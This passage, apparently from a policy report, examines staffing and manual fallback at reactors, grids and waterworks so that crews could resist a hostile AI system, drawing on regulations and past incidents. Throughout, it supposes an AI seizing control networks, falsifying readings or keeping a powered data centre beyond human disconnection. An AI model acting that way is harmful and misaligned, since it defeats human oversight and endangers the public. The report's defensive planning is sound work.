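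The applicant must also assign each safety function to people, automation, active or passive safety features, or the inherent properties of the design. The Code of Federal Regulations defines automation as any device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task, which would seem to include an AI controller. The assignment of functions is a good document to read first when judging a new plant, because it should show whether a safety function depends on software and whether a person could take over.

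### Reactors with nobody on site

The NRC went further for very small reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May as a proposed Part 57. Public comments closed on 15 June, and an executive order set 23 November as the deadline for a final rule. Applicants need to work from the final text, because the NRC was still asking the public whether to allow remote and autonomous operation and, if so, what extra requirements to set.

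Microreactors produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. Developers intend them for remote communities, military bases, disaster relief and other places with no reliable grid. Kaufman found no commercial microreactor operating anywhere as of May 2026, so the proposal is based on experience with research reactors and analysis of designs.

To qualify, a reactor must keep the radiation dose from an accident below 1 rem, which Kaufman compares to a CT scan. The limit for traditional reactors is 25 rem. If the design can stay within its limit without any action by an operator, the NRC would call the plant "operator-independent" and let generally licensed operators run it. Their company would train them, test them with NRC-approved exams, and report their names once a year. They would not need the medical examination that individually licensed operators must pass. The NRC expects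 that at some of these plants, very long periods could pass without anyone having to work the controls by hand.

According to *Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's summary of its proposed rule, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. The NRC would rely on targeted inspections of these plants instead of stationing a full-time inspector at each one. A single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The proposal also covers "facilities without personnel on site", where the company would have to check its stock of more highly enriched fuel at least every six months instead of every twelve.

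The NRC thinks automation could let some facilities run with 10% to 40% of the staff of a large plant. It warns that this may mean more people working alone, less teamwork and fewer checks by colleagues. It worries that nobody would notice if an operator were drunk, exhausted or untrustworthy, so it would have someone watch by live video where nobody can do so in person. The loss of colleagues is more serious when operators have to resist an AI system, because an operator working alone has nobody to consult about an odd instruction.

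Operating reactors as a fleet adds the risk of common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards together. The NRC wants companies to use identical reactors and standardised operating programmes, which makes licensing quicker and lets operators move easily between sites. It also means that one bad software update could affect every reactor in the fleet at once. An operator who can watch ten reactors when one has a fault may be unable to cope when all ten do. A staffing analysis that assumes faults are independent would not account for this.

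The NRC does not expect generally licensed operators to have much influence on radiation safety at operator-independent plants. Its proposal would still give them a senior operator's authority to approve a departure from the licence in an emergency, because the NRC cannot predict every situation a plant might encounter. They would also keep the ability to shut the reactor down immediately.

### Grid control centres and waterworks

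For grid control centres, the standard PER-003 from NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, governs who may do the work. It requires companies that operate the high-voltage grid to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, which they get by passing an examination. Because the grid runs at every hour, in practice this means continuous staffing by certified people. The standard has no table of staffing numbers, and each company largely decides how many people it needs.

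Another NERC standard, IRO-001, allows operators to refuse some instructions. Companies must follow the operating instructions of their region's reliability coordinator unless they physically cannot comply or complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The standard would therefore allow an operator to refuse a dangerous instruction sent in the coordinator's name. But the operator would still have to recognise the danger, and might have only a few minutes to do so.

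Under section 290.46 of Title 30 of the Texas Administrative Code, a plant that treats surface water must have a suitably licensed operator on duty whenever it is running. The plant can run without one if it has continuous monitors for cloudiness and disinfectant, an automatic shutdown, and alarms that summon an operator.

Replacing staff with monitors that shut the plant down automatically is sensible for ordinary faults. If a filter fails at 3am, the monitor stops the plant before much bad water gets out, probably faster than a person would. But the monitors measure only two properties of the water, and they protect the supply only if the shutdown works. If the monitors and pumps were on the same compromised control network, an unstaffed plant could keep running while the readings looked normal. Owners who rely on the exemption would be safer keeping the monitors and their shutdown circuit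 separate from the rest of the automation.

### The case for fewer people

Supporters of remote operation argue mainly that if physics keeps a reactor safe in an accident without any help from operators, there is little reason to keep a large crew on hand. Many microreactors would cool themselves by gravity and natural convection, and according to Power Magazine they would need little or no operator action when something goes wrong. Caroline DeWitte, a co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, complained to Kaufman that the NRC used to make developers assume even these features could fail, although, she said, the physics of the metal made the reactor safe.

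Proponents of smaller crews also argue that fewer people would make fewer mistakes, since an operator with no safety task cannot perform one wrongly. They add that boredom on a night shift doesn't affect automation, and that a protection system reacts before a person has finished reading the alarm.

Cost is the other large consideration. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* explains that the proposal is meant to address the concern that rules written for large reactors may add cost and delay at small ones without a matching gain in safety. A crew that is a minor expense at a plant serving a million homes could make a reactor for one remote village unaffordable, and the village might go on burning diesel. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. This estimate is poor evidence of what smaller crews would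 save, because the NRC attributes the savings to fewer exemption requests and assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years.

Yggdrasil, an oil and gas project in the Norwegian North Sea, shows how the argument works outside the nuclear industry. Its operator, Aker BP, plans to run the field from a control room on land in Stavanger. One production platform, Munin, is designed to have no permanent crew, and a wellhead platform will normally be empty as well. Moving a job ashore means one fewer person living above a large quantity of flammable gas and commuting by helicopter. Scarce specialists can also do more from land, because they can look at a compressor problem without waiting for a flight and help with another platform the same afternoon.

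Critics of the American changes worry mostly about speed. Kaufman cites an official who told the news organisation ProPublica that it was hard to know whether the NRC was removing unnecessary processes or reducing public safety. Paul Dickman, a former chief of staff to the NRC's chair, had high confidence in the agency's staff and pointed out that developers must still prove their designs are safe. Even the Breakthrough Institute thinks Part 57's success will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

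The argument from physics is a good one about radiation. The NRC would judge a microreactor by its worst hypothetical accident, and if even that accident exposes nobody to more than 1 rem, an AI system that seized the reactor probably couldn't cause a radiological disaster. That conclusion depends on the worst-case analysis, which has to cover deliberate misoperation as well as equipment failure.

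But radiation is only part of the reason to have people at a power source, since they can also cut off an AI system's electricity. Power Magazine mentions microgrids for data centres as one use for the new reactors. A reactor could meet every radiation limit, run itself for months, and supply a data centre that nobody on site could disconnect. The remote operator could still order a shutdown, and the data centre's crew, if it had one, could open a breaker. If both sites were unattended, a person would have to drive to one of them. The usual arguments for passive safety don't address this, because a reactor that keeps running safely also keeps supplying the AI system.

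Yggdrasil has a milder version of the same problem. If the link to shore fails, automatic systems can shut the platform down, which usually leaves it safe. If an intruder controls the link, the crew in Stavanger sees only what the intruder allows, and someone has to travel by sea or air to check a valve in person. Having fewer people offshore reduces the everyday risk to workers, while the added risk from a hostile AI system is uncertain. An owner could reasonably accept that tradeoff on a remote platform but reject it at a waterworks that supplies a large city.

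### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commitments on nuclear weapons are about approval. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy statement does not set the size of a launch crew or give anybody a right to sue if the military ignores it, though the services have their own strict procedures.

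In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The commitment is political, with no inspections, and neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

Both commitments concern the last steps before a launch. A president could make the decision personally but still rely on a warning that an AI system had produced or filtered. If the warning were false, human approval would be weak protection, since the president might have only minutes to consider it. Crews who can check warnings against separate sensors are therefore also important, but neither the statute nor the Lima statement specifies such crews.

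### Rules about AI at critical facilities

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system instead of the plant. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that schedules generation or drafts maintenance plans may fall outside this category, although an error in its output could still mislead control room operators.

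Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

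These provisions are closer to what a crew needs than anything in the nuclear staffing rules, but they don't require a crew. A person in a distant office could oversee the system, provided the oversight was adequate for the risk. The stop button may be software. It also stops the AI system but not necessarily the equipment, so a waterworks would still need a way to run its pumps afterwards. Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. The Act has no equivalent rule for opening a dam or disconnecting a city.

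The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these requirements to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Owners should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them. A new plant with a long construction schedule might as well meet Article 14 from the start.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners is more specific about industrial equipment. It leaves people responsible for plant safety. It recommends that owners require human approval at chosen points and build in fail-safes so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. A facility that followed it would have a fairly good basis for manual fallback. But the guidance is voluntary, so inspectors can't fine a waterworks for ignoring it unless a regulator or a contract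 makes part of it compulsory.

### Which rules anticipate a hostile AI?

None of the staffing rules described here was written to deal with an AI system that works against its operators. The NRC wrote its minimum crew requirement in 1983 with accidents in mind. The staffing provisions of Part 53 and the proposed Part 57 refer to automation but do not single out AI. NERC's rules are meant to ensure that grid operators are competent, and the Texas rule is meant to keep drinking water clean.

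The rules that mention AI come closer to addressing autonomous systems. The commitments on nuclear weapons are meant to stop governments from letting a machine decide whether to use them, and keeping that decision with people would also make an AI takeover harder. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is written mainly for systems that make mistakes or that people trust too much. Elsewhere, the Act recognises that the most capable general-purpose models could escape human control, but it places the resulting duties on the companies that develop them. A power station that only buys electricity-forecasting software has no such duty. CISA, ASD and their partners are concerned with AI that fails, misleads its users or gives attackers a new way in.

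Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a crew could resist an AI system. A regulator who judges a staffing plan by radiation dose has no reason to object if an owner removes the night shift from a plant that is safe without it. The owner can still include that shift for another reason, such as keeping someone close to the breakers. Under the proposed Part 57, the plan would become part of the operating licence, so a later manager could not cut the shift to save money unless the NRC approved an amendment.

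## Deciding which posts to fill and how many people they take

An owner deciding who should be on the night shift begins by listing the actions at the site that could cause grave or irreversible harm, whether a person, a fault or an AI system starts them. For each action, the owner works out how much time there is between its start and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The owner then compares this with the time people need to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, including the walk or drive to the equipment.

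Margin = time available − (detect + diagnose + decide + act)

This example uses invented times, in minutes, for a waterworks with an operator on site.

| Event | Available | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure surge in a large main | Under 0.1 | | | | | Negative |
| Too much of a treatment chemical | 120 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| Pumps stop and the reservoir runs down | 480 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 380 |

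No crew, however large, could stop the pressure surge, so it needs simple automatic protection, such as a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure and works without software or a network. The reservoir leaves time for somebody to drive in from home. The chemical is the reason to have a person on site all night, because an hour's drive would cut the margin from 70 minutes to 10.

Owners can also give the crew more time to respond by limiting how fast a setting may change. For an action that does harm only if it goes ahead, such as opening a dam's gates, requiring human approval works better than relying on a quick crew, because the gates stay shut while the crew decides. This is true only if waiting is safe, which it may not be during a flood.

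The number of posts depends on what could go wrong at the same time. Independent faults rarely coincide, so one operator can usually cover several of the actions on the list. But an AI system with access to the whole control network could cause several faults at once, so the owner should count the people needed for the worst plausible combination. The owner should also question the detection times. Fifteen minutes is realistic if the chemical monitor works, but if an intruder has falsified its readings, operators may not learn of the problem until a customer calls.

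### How the NRC checks a staffing analysis

The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005) sets out 11 steps for reviewing a nuclear plant's request for an exemption from the legal minimum crew. Reviewers first establish what the company wants to change and how it plans to run the plant. They check that it has analysed the hardest conditions, including fatigue, heavy workloads and problems that staff must reason through because no procedure fits. They also look at experience from similar plants and from other industries, such as chemical manufacturing.

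Much as in the waterworks example, the company next lists the functions that keep the plant safe and allocates each to people, automatic systems or both. It then breaks the human functions into tasks and estimates how much time each requires and how much is available. The NRC wants a statistical distribution of the time required, or at least a typical minimum and maximum. An average can be badly misleading. If crews usually diagnosed the chemical fault in 20 minutes but one in ten took 95, the slow crews would be too late. In the task analysis, the company also has to consider understaffing, how long people have been awake, and where they are in their daily cycle of alertness.

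The company defines jobs based on the tasks, and reviewers look for duties that conflict. For example, a supervisor who has to keep an overview of the plant may lose track of it while working the controls or answering questions from outside. The NRC describes a hypothetical new job for a specialist who troubleshoots the plant's software and takes control if the software fails. A facility that lets AI near its control system might well want such a post.

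The company then proposes a staffing plan and tests it. The NRC considers its review of these tests the most important step, because the tests show how people, equipment and automation work together under the chosen conditions. The guidance describes the policy behind the existing legal minimums as having enough operators to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them".

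The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) adapts this method for new reactors under Part 53, whose staffing plans do not start from a fixed minimum. The guidance covers plants whose operators hold individual licences. If staff have to travel from home or log in from another office, the plan must state how long this is expected to take, and reviewers check that the times are short enough. The plan must also describe any allowance for running temporarily below the minimum crew.

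The guidance is more specific than the 2022 draft about the engineer who supports the shift. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes, measured until an on-site engineer reaches the crew or a remote engineer answers the request. The engineer and the crew need a main and a backup means of communication, different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both. An engineer may serve several similar plants if the company has analysed the workload.

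A plant can leave out a post if its crew has enough time to call for help. The NRC approved a staffing plan for the reactor company NuScale that had no dedicated technical advisor, partly because the crew would have ample time to get help without endangering the plant. Similarly, the NRC expects reactors licensed under Part 53 to need very few operator actions in an accident, if any. An owner who also wants people to be able to disconnect a data centre from the reactor has to add that task to the list and work out its time margin separately.

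### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025, although both countries had grid operators on duty. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were affected. It summarises the final report of a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and related bodies. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the panel's findings in March 2026. None of the causes the panel identified involved AI, but the blackout is useful because investigators' almost second-by-second reconstruction shows fairly precisely when people could still have affected the outcome.

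The evening before the blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report. Another unit replaced it overnight, but Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran security assessments in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Voltages began to vary noticeably at 10:30.

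Shortly after noon, the grid's power and frequency began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They switched on more lines, reduced the flow of electricity from Spain to France, and changed how the direct-current link between the two countries worked. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

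| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
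| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The cascade was driven by reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion, κ, to the electricity they generated:

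Reactive power absorbed = κ × power generated

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give an example in which κ is about 0.203. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the 48 seconds after 12:32, so they absorbed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less than before. The voltage rose, and a protection device at Granada disconnected the transformer. The generation behind it had been absorbing another 165 megavars, so losing it raised the voltage further, which caused other plants to disconnect.

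Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators had to switch them by hand from the control room. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. According to ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage in that time.

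A larger night or day crew would not have changed this. Operators had 19 seconds between the first disconnection and the second to notice the problem, understand it, choose a reactor and switch it on. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, which the time-margin test would also support.

The blackout also showed the limits of automatic protection. According to Power Magazine, some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Disconnecting may have protected their equipment, but it spread the failure. The emergency scheme that disconnects customers to save the grid worked as designed, but its designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, and it could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Leaving a fast event to a machine helps only if engineers have foreseen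 that kind of event and tested how the machine's response affects the rest of the system.

People had a better chance to intervene earlier, because about ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the rapid rise in voltage, which is long enough to switch a reactor. But by 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, so the control room had little reason for alarm. According to pv magazine, the operators also couldn't see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Additional staff would not have been able to see it either.

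People still disagree about how much the operators should have foreseen. Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that the panel found no breach or conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout, and that all its analyses showed the system met the security criteria. A speaker in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, said companies had warned the operator about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that same morning. The panel's report was not meant to assign liability. If the speaker is right, people had days to act, and the failure was in how they responded to the warnings.

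After the collapse, crews restarted some power stations without outside electricity and brought in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart regions from within failed, so operators re-energised them from neighbouring areas. About half of demand was back by 22:00, according to NESO's *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, and Red Eléctrica (2025) reported 99.95% by 07:00 the next morning. Iberdrola España, a large electricity company, says it kept more than 900 employees on duty around the clock to run nearly 400 generating plants and control centres, with another 1,000 at distribution facilities.

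Continuous staffing is therefore most useful before and after the fast phase of a crisis. Beforehand, operators can keep reserves ready and notice shrinking margins. Afterwards, they can rebuild the system. If an AI system caused a similar cascade, the crew would probably be too slow to intervene in the first minute too, so the owner should plan the shift around the hours before and after it.

### When other operators use AI

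A crew's margin may shrink even if its own facility uses no AI. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI capabilities. The grid performed well until a critical mass of operators had AI, and then its performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these often unexpected actions and to respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate.

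This result comes from a model, and a real grid could start to suffer at quite a different point. But the mechanism is plausible, and it affects the hardest part of the time-margin test. Experienced operators diagnose a problem partly by recognising what a neighbouring control centre is doing. If the neighbour's behaviour becomes unfamiliar, diagnosis takes longer, while the grid may be changing faster.

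The simulations do not justify keeping AI off the grid. A separate study by the same organisation modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. AI that shifted demand to cheaper times of day improved reserves but hardly affected prices, while AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Such reports would help a staffing planner, who otherwise cannot know when neighbours have changed how they operate and the old diagnosis times no longer apply.

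### How many people a post takes

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee might work about 1,700 of them on shift, after holidays, leave and training. One post that somebody must fill at every hour therefore takes just over five people:

8,760 ÷ 1,700 = 5.15

The table assumes a salary of $100,000, plus 40% for benefits, payroll taxes and other employment costs, so each person costs $140,000 a year. It rounds staff numbers up to whole people.

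| Posts | People by calculation | People to employ | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.15 | 6 | $840,000 |
| 3 | 15.46 | 16 | $2.24 million |
| 4 | 20.61 | 21 | $2.94 million |

The first three posts might be a control room operator, a floor operator and a shift supervisor. The fourth allows double staffing, so that a second qualified person can check or refuse a dangerous step. It adds five people and $700,000 a year, which is a small expense for a large power station but could be a serious one for a small town's waterworks. The waterworks might do better to share a crew with its neighbours or redesign the plant so that fewer actions need a quick response.

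The NRC guidance can serve as a rough check on this arithmetic. It refers reviewers to an existing standard for large reactors, under which a plant should have enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations. If five people shared one post, each would work 1,752 hours a year, and there would be no spare staff.

With 12-hour shifts that overlap by half an hour, handovers add 365 hours per post each year, or about a fifth of a person. Owners sometimes avoid this by having the outgoing operator leave as soon as the new one arrives. The overlap is worth keeping at a site guarding against AI, because the conversation between the two operators may be the only record of the night that no computer has processed.

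### Sickness, vacancies and fatigue

The crew of 21 has almost no slack. It can work 35,700 hours a year, and four posts need 35,040. If sickness takes 5% of those working hours, the crew falls 1,125 hours short. If two of the 21 positions are also vacant, the remaining 19 people have to cover 4,355 missing hours, or about four and a half hours of overtime each per week. With five vacancies, overtime rises to about 11 hours each per week. Some tired employees will then leave, which increases the overtime for those who stay.

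To cover 5% sickness without overtime, the owner needs 22 people on staff. If a tenth of positions are usually vacant, the owner needs to budget for 25, because 24 would leave slightly fewer than 22 filled. At the assumed cost, 25 filled positions would come to $3.5 million a year. An owner who budgets for 21 will rely on overtime from the first winter.

US nuclear rules limit how much overtime an owner can use. Under Part 26 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, operators and other workers with important safety duties may generally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They normally need at least 10 hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. A plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average to no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks. The NRC has been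 revising many of its rules in 2026, so a planner should check the current text.

These limits are more useful for planning a long crisis than for deciding how many people to hire, for which they are a poor basis. Just over three people could fill a post by working 54 hours a week all year, but they would have no holidays and no reserve for an emergency. In a crisis, the length matters. NESO has until the end of 2026 to be able to restore all of Great Britain's electricity demand within five days of a national blackout. Two crews alternating 12-hour shifts would each work 60 hours in that time, which is within the American weekly limit, but they would exceed it on a seventh day. A facility that might have to run without its automation for more than a week therefore needs at least a third crew that knows how to work by hand.

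Average sickness rates also don't reflect the worst case, in which many people fall ill together. If a third of the 21 employees were absent, the other 14 would have to work 48 hours a week to fill four posts. If ten were absent, the other 11 would have to work about 61 hours. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the NRC told the nuclear industry that it was prepared to grant exemptions from its work-hour limits case by case, according to Energize Weekly's *NRC to grant waivers for work-hour limits at nuclear units* (2020). This was a reasonable way to keep reactors staffed, but tired people would have had to work more when they had the fewest colleagues to check their work.

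Filling a staff shortage can take years because new people need training. In 2025, US officials put the shortage of air traffic controllers at roughly 3,000, and a new controller typically needs two or three years to become fully certified. Many sites can also lose staff at once for reasons other than illness. During the federal government shutdown that November, controllers were working without pay and more of them stayed at home. The government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports. Air traffic managers can reduce the number of aircraft when they are short of staff, but a waterworks has to keep supplying drinking water, so its owner needs a reserve of trained people before a shortage starts.

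### On site, remote or on call

An owner who cannot afford 21 people will consider having operators watch several sites from one control room, or calling them in from home. Both can work well for ordinary faults. A remote operator may even notice a problem sooner than someone on site, by comparing readings from ten similar plants. But both arrangements are less dependable if an AI system might control the networks they rely on.

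| | On site | Remote | On call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before working a hand control | A few minutes' walk | Travel time, unless somebody else is on site | Time to answer and wake up, plus travel time |
| Networks it needs | None for hand controls and local instruments | A working, honest link for both data and commands | An alarm that detects the fault and a way to reach the person |
| Staff per site | About five people per post | Fewer, because several sites share a crew | Fewer, with standby pay |

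In the waterworks example, a remote operator with a working link might stop the chemical pump in two minutes, leaving a margin of 73 minutes, slightly more than the operator on site would have. If the link carries false readings, the remote operator may never start to diagnose the problem. If the link fails, somebody has to drive to the plant. An hour's drive leaves a margin of 10 minutes if the operator already knows what is wrong, and a flooded road would use up that margin.

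On-call staff depend on working communications to be called in. During the Iberian restoration, voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators, though those of the national grid operators kept working. The expert panel recommends that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication and data links that survive a blackout and do not depend on public networks. An on-call operator's ordinary mobile phone does not meet this standard because it relies on a public network.

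One precaution is to send someone to the site whenever contact fails for more than a few minutes, without waiting to find out why. This deals with a broken link but not with one that carries false data. Owners should therefore calculate every margin twice, once with the networks working and once assuming an intruder controls them. Remote or on-call staffing is enough for an action if the second margin is positive. If it is negative, the owner should either staff the post on site or leave the action to automatic protection that cannot be reached from the network.

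## Giving the crew instruments, hand controls and practice of their own

Being on site helps operators only if they can check a pump, stop it and call for help without the network that connects it to their screens. An intruder who controls that network can falsify the readings and cancel commands, so an operator who relies on a screen is hardly better off beside the pump than in another city. Several past incidents indicate what equipment and practice a crew needs. Human attackers or ordinary faults and mistakes caused them, but a crew facing a hostile AI system would have much the same problem.

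### When the screens look normal

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed how the machines ran while the control room's displays showed normal operation. More operators watching the same displays would not have helped. A separately wired speed gauge with its own dial would have shown a different reading from the screen, but an operator would still have had to check the gauge and trust it over the screen.

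A screen can also mislead people when nobody has tampered with it. On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose alarm software had stalled without warning. The times below come from NERC's final report of July 2004, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began* (2003).

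| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that disconnected and reconnected |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails; computer staff respond but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | Trees cause the first of three major lines to disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
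| 15:46 | It may already be too late to prevent the blackout |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts a cascade that nobody can stop |

The operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault in the alarm system, although on a typical day it would have printed scores of routine alarms in that time. Neighbours phoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because they contradicted their own, outdated information. Some of the pen charts on the control room wall had frozen at their last reading and were drawing flat lines, and the task force found no indication that any operator noticed.

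Some of FirstEnergy's charts received their signals directly instead of through the failed computers, and they worked all afternoon. But they mostly showed the grid's frequency, so the operators could learn very little from them about which lines they had lost. An independent instrument has to measure the thing that could go wrong. NERC thought a map board or similar overview display would have let the operators see the lost lines in time, even without alarms.

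A simpler precaution would have been a test alarm that sounds every ten minutes, so that silence means a fault. If the operators had noticed that the first test alarm failed to sound at 14:24, they would have had 41 minutes before the first major line disconnected. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so they could have watched the grid by checking the screens one at a time. A test alarm would not expose an intruder who keeps it running and suppresses the real alarms, so the crew needs a separate instrument to detect that.

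### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, says the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025).

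The control room operators could do very little. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the intruders had locked them out of their workstations. The intruders had also damaged the devices that carry commands to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering their computers. The intruders interfered with backup power at at least one company and flooded a call centre with calls.

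Field crews ended the outage by going to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual, and closing the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported for the news service EnergyWire that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

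The number of people matters as much as the switches. Suppose a company has to visit 50 substations, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. Ten teams would make five visits each and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Three teams would need more than 11 hours, because at least one team would have to make 17 visits.

Keeping the grid running by hand takes even more people. If each of the 50 substations needed one person at all hours, two crews on 12-hour shifts would need 100 people. All three companies were still running under constraints when CISA published its account two months later.

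The attack on Ukraine's grid is strong evidence that hand controls and field crews can shorten an outage. It is much weaker evidence that a crew can prevent one, because the power was already off when the crews set out. Once a crew had put a breaker under manual control, the attackers could not reopen it. This nearly meets Gruetzemacher's condition for an emergency shutdown.

### Poland in December 2025

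Ten years later, attackers disrupted energy sites in Poland during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on 29 December against at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. Substations at such farms typically have no staff. The grid companies lost contact with the substations and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attack.

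The attackers did more to the equipment at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the intruder became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 that morning, and that a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at around 7:00. Staff began to restore them at about 7:30 and kept the outage short, so no customer lost heat or electricity. The intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10.

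This is a better result for people on site than the one in Ukraine, because customers noticed nothing. But the staff did not know they were dealing with an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff assumed one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. The plant reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and the analysis took more than three months. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the other attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

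A crew can evidently restore service without knowing why it stopped. That is reassuring in an ordinary attack, but risky if an adaptive AI system is still in the network, because it could monitor the repair and interfere with the restored equipment. The repair also destroyed evidence, because staff erased the logs when they reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. A plant with spare controllers could install those and keep the old ones for investigators. It should also keep a copy of the programs offline, since an intruder who could alter the backups would control the restored plant.

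### Two accounts of Oldsmar

The attack on the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, a popular example of an alert operator stopping an intruder, may never have happened. In the first account, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), someone gained remote access to the plant's computer twice on 5 February 2021. The operator wasn't concerned the first time, because supervisors often logged in remotely. That afternoon, the operator saw a remote user raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, in the water. It went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), and the operator immediately lowered it.

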